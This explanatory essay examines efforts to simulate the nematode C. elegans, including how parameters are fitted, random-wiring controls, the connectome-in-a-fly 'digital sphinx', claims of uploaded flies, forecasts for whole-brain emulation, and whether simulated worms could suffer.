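Calcium signals also change more slowly than the voltage they stand in for, and researchers are still developing voltage indicators for the worm. Filming without stimulation is easier, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that more than one set of parameters often fits such recordings. The Asterisk essay concedes that its methods may miss extrasynaptic signalling, changes over the worm's life and the effects of a neuron's shape.

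### Borrowing from other animals

When measurements from C. elegans aren't yet available, a modeller can borrow values from other species, as OpenWorm planned to do for ion channels. Related channels often work in similar ways because they descend from a common ancestor, and researchers have studied some of them in mammals for decades. Borrowing values requires no new experiments, and anyone can replace a borrowed value once it has been measured in the worm.

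Its weakness is that a small difference in a channel can greatly change how a neuron behaves. A channel that opens at −20 millivolts in one species and −40 in another could turn a quiet neuron into an active one. Models of whole neurons transfer even less well. The worm lacks the voltage-gated sodium channels that produce electrical spikes in most animals, so a standard model of a mammalian neuron would behave wrongly.

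Borrowing from a related channel also can't establish how many copies of a channel each neuron has. In the membrane equation, modellers can use a related channel to estimate the shape of pₖ, the fraction of pores open at a given voltage, but gₖ, the total conductance, depends on the individual cell. Gene-expression data now show which channels each type of neuron makes, but give only a rough idea of how many. Modellers often avoid the problem by giving every neuron the same values, as OpenWorm does. A reviewer of Wang's *Dimorphic neural network architecture prioritizes sexual-related behaviors in male Caenorhabditis elegans* called this standard practice, despite known differences among the neurons.

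### Fitting the values

The third way is to have a computer search for values that make the model behave like the worm, as the Hiroshima group did in its 2004–05 models. The group's simulated worm responded correctly to a poke on the head but did little else. The researchers had trained the model to produce that response, so the response isn't evidence that the values were right.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions published in 2024, is a much more ambitious fitted model. It contains 136 neurons involved in sensation and movement, each with a realistic branching shape divided into many electrical compartments. The team tuned a few representative neurons to match electrical recordings and used them as templates for others. They then adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of model neurons was as correlated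 as that of the corresponding pairs in calcium recordings of real worms. The network drives a soft body in simulated fluid and receives sensory input from the body's surroundings. OpenWorm's standard model has not closed this loop. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do.

BAAIWorm improves on the Hiroshima approach because it is fitted to the activity of neurons, not just to the behaviour the modellers wanted. But two neurons may be active together because either one drives the other or because something else drives both. A network can therefore match every correlation and still respond wrongly when someone stimulates one neuron. Its 136 neurons are also only 45% of the worm's total, half of what Zanichelli and colleagues require for a whole brain.

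A fitted model can match the data with the wrong values. The neuroscientist Eve Marder's work on crab and lobster circuits showed that quite different combinations of channel and synapse strengths can produce nearly the same rhythm. Defenders of fitting reply that animals also tune their nervous systems as they develop, so training a model may imitate a real process. That is a reason to expect that some good set of values exists, but the set an algorithm finds may still differ from the worm's.

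### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In the 2026 paper *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues showed how misleading a fitted model can be by using the worm's connectome to control the simulated body of a fruit fly. Their criticism was aimed most directly at Eon Systems, a company that had announced it had uploaded a fly.

The middle of their model is a network of the worm's 302 neurons, with connections set by the connectome. Around it they placed an ordinary artificial neural network with two parts. One turns sensations from the fly's body into input for the worm neurons, and the other turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The team trained only these two parts, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Here the program earned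 reward for matching the recorded movements of real flies, and the trained model walked realistically.

A worm has no legs, so there is no reason to think its connectome contains instructions for walking. Brunton's team argued that a randomly connected network could have worked equally well, because all the learning happened in the part that drives the legs. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that even 300 neurons produce activity varied enough for deep learning to map onto leg movements.

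But the team had not tried a random network. The reviewers for the journal eLife, which published the preprint unrevised with their comments, saw this as a significant gap. One asked for comparisons with a random network, a shuffled connectome and some other simple system in place of the worm's brain. The same reviewer complained that the team had not said how hard the walking task was, which matters because walking is a poor test of any brain model if a very simple system can learn to imitate a few steps.

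Another reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might supply a useful rhythm to the legs, making the model less absurd than it looks. A third thought it might be much harder to make the worm's connectome support navigation by sight, and asked how the team would have recognised a meaningless model if they had not deliberately built one.

Given these objections, the worm's wiring may have contributed something to the sphinx's behaviour. But the sphinx still shows that a connectome model with a large trained component can behave realistically with wiring from the wrong animal, so realistic behaviour is not enough to validate the wiring or the values attached to it.

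### When random wiring does better

In the September 2026 study by Nichele, randomised networks often beat the worm's wiring as the fixed core, or reservoir, of a trained network. The sphinx works in much the same way, though its trained parts are larger. Sending signals into and out of the reservoir through biologically sensible neurons did not reliably help, and the worm's age made no consistent difference.

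A reservoir's score depends on how the experimenter sets it up, so this result doesn't prove that the wiring is useless. Churchland and colleagues tested the worm's wiring against altered versions under 96 combinations of settings. They measured general abilities, such as how well a network's current activity preserves past inputs. Versions that scored higher also tended to be more sensitive to the settings, while the worm's own wiring was relatively stable.

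Part of the explanation lies in a routine adjustment. Before testing a network, researchers usually rescale its connections:

W = (ρₜ / ρᵣ) W′

W′ is the table of original connection strengths and W is the rescaled table. ρᵣ is the original network's spectral radius, a measure of how strongly it feeds activity back into itself, and ρₜ is the target value. Suppose the target is 1, and the spectral radius is 10 for the real wiring and 5 for a shuffled version. Rescaling multiplies the real connections by 0.1 and the shuffled ones by 0.2, so the shuffled network keeps twice as large a share of its original connection strength. Churchland and colleagues found that this rescaling was closely associated with the trade-off between score and stability. A shuffled network can therefore outperform the real one partly because of the rescaling, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the wiring.

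### Which controls a fitted model needs

The basic control is to replace the worm's wiring with random wiring and see whether the model still works. Two studies of the fruit fly show that the method of randomising can decide the result. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated animals that searched for food, some with a fly's wiring and some with randomised copies. In the fly's wiring, only 0.012% of the output from the smell system went directly to the groups of neurons that command movement. In two standard randomisations it was more than 10%, which gave the random animals shortcuts from smell to movement that the fly lacks. The random animals were ahead at the final test. A fair random network should preserve the length of these paths as well as the number of connections each neuron has.

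An unfair control can also favour the real wiring. Many models of the fly's visual system use values trained with the real wiring in place. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) examined one such model, with 734 trained values, and replaced its wiring with a mirror image. The mirrored network could do nearly as well as the original, but with the values tuned for the original, it did worse than a network with scrambled wiring. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the values afresh for each wiring, with the same amount of training, and holding all the networks to whatever physiological measurements exist.

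A fitted model also has to predict data it was not fitted to. Boyden and Körding suggest deleting an ion channel or stimulating a neuron in both the model and a living worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) partly does this for the circuit that switches the worm between forward and backward movement. It compares the model's responses when each neuron is stimulated in turn with Randi's measurements for the same neurons. Repeating the fit from different starting values would be a further check. If several fits match the training data equally well but predict different responses to stimulating a neuron, the data have not determined the fitted values.

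Randi's atlas is large enough to support a stricter version of this test for the head. Modellers could train two networks, one with the worm's own wiring and one with shuffled wiring, on the responses to stimulating some of the neurons, then have each predict the responses to stimulating the others. If the worm's own wiring predicted these unseen responses better, that would be evidence that the connectome provided something that training alone could not.

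## What the worm is taken to show about brain emulation and digital minds

In 2014 news outlets reported that scientists had uploaded a worm's mind into a LEGO robot. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Others argue that if nobody can emulate the worm's 302 neurons after decades of trying, a human emulation must be centuries away.

### The worm in the LEGO robot

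Timothy Busbice, one of OpenWorm's founders, built the robot. Smithsonian magazine's *We've Put a Worm's Mind in a Lego Robot's Body* described how it worked. A sonar sensor replaced the worm's nose neurons, and the motor neurons on each side of the worm's body drove the robot's left and right motors. A program based on the connectome linked the sensor to the motors. Stimulating the nose made the robot stop moving forward, and stimulating a food sensor made it advance.

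Each simulated neuron multiplied its inputs by their weights, added them up, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. In *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms*, Kaufman wrote that Busbice seemed to have set every weight to +1 or −1. With those weights, a neuron with a threshold of 2 fires when four excitatory inputs and one inhibitory input are active (4 − 1 = 3), regardless of how strong those five connections are in the real worm.

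Kaufman couldn't tell how Busbice had decided which connections were inhibitory. His best guess was that the signs came from the Hiroshima group's fitted model. If so, the robot behaved like a worm partly because somebody had already selected for wormlike behavior. The weights were also fixed, so the robot couldn't learn. And a sonar sensor wired straight to the motors could make a robot stop at an obstacle without a connectome.

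### Eon's fly

Eon started from better material, including a model of the whole fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. The model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, based on a connectome called FlyWire. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube also fired, as they do in a real fly. A second model, of the fly's visual system, accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to different sights, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*.

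Eon connected both models to an existing simulation of the fly's body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" with 91% "behavior accuracy", but did not say what the 91% measured. He named Larson and Anders Sandberg among Eon's advisers. Shiu works on Eon's fly and co-wrote the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so several people who assess this field have ties to the company.

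Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more modest account. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body, of which a real fly has over 1,000. Eon set by hand how strongly each of those few affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The visual activity shown in Eon's video has little effect on what the virtual fly does, and the model does not include learning or hunger.

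*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique from the same month, pointed out that a short script could replace the brain by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. The critique replied that, by this standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon used it, and so is any model that uses some anatomical data.

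### Hobby projects and an untrained fly

On 3 September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus released the connectome of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which FlyWire lacks. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) reported that within days programmers had connected the connectome to Doom, Minecraft and Super Mario 64, in which Mario repeatedly bumped into walls.

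Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the projects whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one track and could not play others. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, which made the connectome "beside the point". The digital sphinx, the worm connectome that walked in a fly's body, had shown the same problem that spring.

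Stronger evidence that the wiring matters came in October. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated a female fly's 172,433 neurons with Shiu's settings and without any training. They placed the network in a virtual body among obstacles and sources of odour, and it reached 95% of the sources. They also made the comparison with random wiring that the sphinx lacked. When they shuffled the wiring, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the network reached 18%.

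But the network does less of the navigating than those figures suggest. A hand-written rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and calculates the turn. The connectome supplies one number, which sets how strongly the fly approaches or avoids the smell. In a smaller test, the researchers deleted the mushroom body, the brain region that produces this number, and the fly reached none of three sources. When they replaced its output with a constant, the fly reached all three. The real wiring produces an approach signal that shuffled wiring doesn't, but it doesn't calculate the route.

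The team's tests without a body are better evidence. After writing down what would count as success, they stimulated 15 pathways whose roles biologists already know. Seven, including pathways for escape and grooming, behaved as predicted and failed when shuffled. One of the seven, from sugar to feeding, is weaker evidence because Shiu's team had originally set their constant to produce that response. Even so, the result is better than anything comparable for the worm, where Randi's team found that real signals differ from what the anatomy predicts.

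### Kaufman's 250 years

Kaufman (2011), in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, used the worm to estimate when a human emulation might arrive. He had expected to find a successful worm simulation in the literature and found three projects that had stalled or never finished. His estimate was:

(100 / 10) × (15 + 10) = 250 years

People had already worked on the worm for about 15 years, and he expected them to need 10 more. He guessed that a human brain would require 100 times as much discovery, and that early success would attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold. On the forum LessWrong, he instead counted from the 1986 connectome and got 350 years.

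He admitted that the uncertainties were huge. If a human brain required 20 times the discovery instead of 100, his estimate would be 50 years. His estimate of ten years for the worm also proved too optimistic. If the worm takes another ten years from 2026, the total from the same starting date will be 40 years, which implies 400 for a human. The human estimate grows by ten years for every year the worm remains unsolved, even if nobody works on it that year.

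David Dalrymple, then planning Nemaload, was far more confident. In the comments on *Whole Brain Emulation*, the LessWrong version of Kaufman's post, he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that one would exist by the start of 2020. When others objected, he gave a 0.16% chance that the worm was hard enough to take eight years. He agreed that this was probably the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but said that knowing about it did not make it go away. Users of a forecasting site later marked both predictions wrong.

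Larson told CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be. In 2021 a widely read LessWrong post found that neither his project nor Dalrymple's had made significant progress, and repeated Kaufman's pessimistic conclusion. After people in the field responded, its author added that lack of funding had been a major cause.

### Was the worm a fair test?

In his estimate, Kaufman treats the years that passed as a measure of how hard the problem is, but few people were working on it. His list of everyone who seemed to have been involved in simulating the worm had 16 names. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that even in 2025 fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation of any kind. OpenWorm and Nemaload were also short of money.

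Money would not have guaranteed success. The Human Brain Project won about €1 billion from the European Union in 2013 to simulate the human brain and did not meet its goals, as Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* recounts. But that project attempted a vastly larger brain with far less data, so it is weak evidence of what the same money would have done for the worm. Future funding is uncertain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, and that spending $100 million on them before human-level AI arrives is probably not cost-effective.

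The early projects also lacked good enough tools, and had stalled by the time better microscopes and calcium indicators arrived in the mid-2010s. The lack of tools explains the slow progress of the first 15 years better than that of the last ten. Researchers still have not recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once, and the best recordings cover about half. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), blames the worm's movement, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

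Zanichelli and colleagues report one estimate of how much more data a worm emulation might need. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity for about 20 time steps of 0.7 seconds each. The error fell as they added data, and extrapolating that trend suggests that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. That is a large number, but worms are cheap. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the existing data and covers only spontaneous activity, so a network that predicted 180 steps could still respond incorrectly to a poke.

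People disagree most about whether the worm is a good guide to larger brains. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth told Kaufman in 2011 that a well-mapped part of a mammal's brain, such as the retina, might be far easier to emulate than the worm. He also relayed a warning from David Hall, who runs WormAtlas, that nobody should spend time simulating the worm with the data then available. Larson replied that biologists knew far more about the worm than about any retina, which had no connectome at the time. He also thought a simulation was useful before the data were complete, because experimenters could use it to find out which measurements were missing.

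The worm is easier to study than any mammal, but most of its neurons do not fire spikes, and it relies heavily on signals outside synapses. A model that treats neurons as simple spiking units therefore suits the fly better than the worm, which may partly explain why untrained fly models have done well. If so, slow progress on the worm is weaker evidence about emulating human brains, and success would be less encouraging than supporters of worm emulation hope.

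Two kinds of failure would support Kaufman's inference. In the first, a well-funded team records and stimulates nearly all the neurons in thousands of worms, fits its models to the results, and still cannot predict what a new worm will do. That would suggest that neuroscientists are missing something basic about how neurons work. In the second, which a LessWrong commenter described in 2011, a worm emulation has worked for a decade but nobody has made progress on a snail. That would suggest that each larger brain needs its own long research programme, which is the assumption behind Kaufman's factor of 100.

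Neither has happened, because nobody has run the first programme and no worm emulation exists. The record is evidence against Dalrymple's confidence and against the view that the connectome and some guesswork would be enough. But it gives no good reason to prefer an estimate of 250 years to one of 50.

### Recent forecasts

Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slow progress in emulating the worm to immature tools and the lack of any group able to combine recording, mapping and modelling. They give no date for success. They recommend collecting detailed data on worms, fish larvae and flies to find out which biological details an emulation needs before funding work on mammals.

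Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the general neuroscientists they contacted responded, so the sample may not represent the field. Schons's forecast draws on conversations with more than 50 researchers.

| Forecast | Worm | Fly or fish larva | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
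| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, median answer | 2045 | not given | 2065 | 2125 |
| Schons | not given | 2029–2034 | 2030s | late 2040s |

Schons expects a human emulation at about the time the typical neuroscientist in the survey expects a worm emulation. His dates depend on funding that nobody has committed, about $100 million for the first small brain, $1 billion for a mouse and tens of billions for a human. He allows that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, and a 50-year delay would push it close to 2100. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because the main bottlenecks involve physically handling biological tissue.

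Other estimates vary as widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits Sandberg and Bostrom with an estimate of a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. A neuroscientist quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* would be "shocked" to see mind uploading within a century.

Schons's optimistic dates are for the first emulations, not for uploads of particular people. He expects these emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not carry any one person's memories. Neuroscientists disagree about whether a scan could ever recover memories. The survey's respondents gave a median estimate of 41% for the chance that a brain preserved by the best current method would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%,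 so few of them gave estimates near the median.

### Could a simulated worm be harmed?

If a worm can suffer, a good enough copy of one might suffer too. *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios* (2025), a survey of experts, counts a human brain emulation as a digital mind if it can experience what a biological human can. It does not count an AI system merely because it can do nearly all human work. What matters is whether the system can have experiences that are good or bad for it. For a simulated worm, the argument has three premises:

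1. Worms have such experiences.
2. Anything that reproduces the right functions of a worm's nervous system has them too.
3. This particular model reproduces those functions.

Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether worms feel anything. Worms avoid chemicals and temperatures that they have learned to associate with harm, but simple mechanisms could produce that behaviour. In 2016 Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued that insects probably have subjective experience and nematodes probably do not, because an insect's brain builds a unified model of the animal moving through space. Kristin Andrews argued in 2024 that researchers should start from the hypothesis that all animals are conscious, and noted that *C. elegans* already shows several of the usual markers of consciousness. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, asks whether there is a realistic possibility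 of feeling that it would be irresponsible to ignore. He thinks there is for insects, which would give an accurate emulation of a fly a stronger claim to concern than most people would grant an accurate emulation of a worm.

The best-known argument that copying function is enough for consciousness comes from David Chalmers. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so if experience faded along the way, a clear-thinking person would be completely wrong about their own experience and never notice. Chalmers finds that implausible. John Searle disagreed, arguing that simulating a mind doesn't create one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also conflicts with Chalmers's view because it ties consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware.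 On this theory, an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, however accurate its simulation.

OpenWorm's progress is relevant only to whether its model reproduces the right functions, and at present the model almost certainly doesn't. It cannot learn, and its body sends no signals back to its neurons, so its nervous system cannot register anything that happens to the simulated worm as harm. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) states that whole-brain simulation of a nematode "has only recently begun to be achieved". That is fair if it means that models now reproduce some of the worm's behaviour, but the moral argument needs a model that also reproduces the causes of that behaviour. A model that doesn't might still feel something for another reason, but its resemblance to a worm would not be grounds for thinking so.

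People disagree on the same question about the fly. Andregg said that nobody knows what Eon's fly experiences, and promised it "a rich environment, not just a test box". In September, after a Reddit user suggested that hobbyists were torturing virtual flies, Mineault replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He then made technical points about how little of a fly these models reproduce. These points give good reason to doubt that today's models feel anything, but they would not apply to a faithful emulation.

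Sandberg has proposed a cautious rule for that case, which is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and to treat it accordingly. For a worm, this would require little, since laboratories routinely kill worms and few people object. It would matter more if worms do feel, because anyone with the software could run a million copies.
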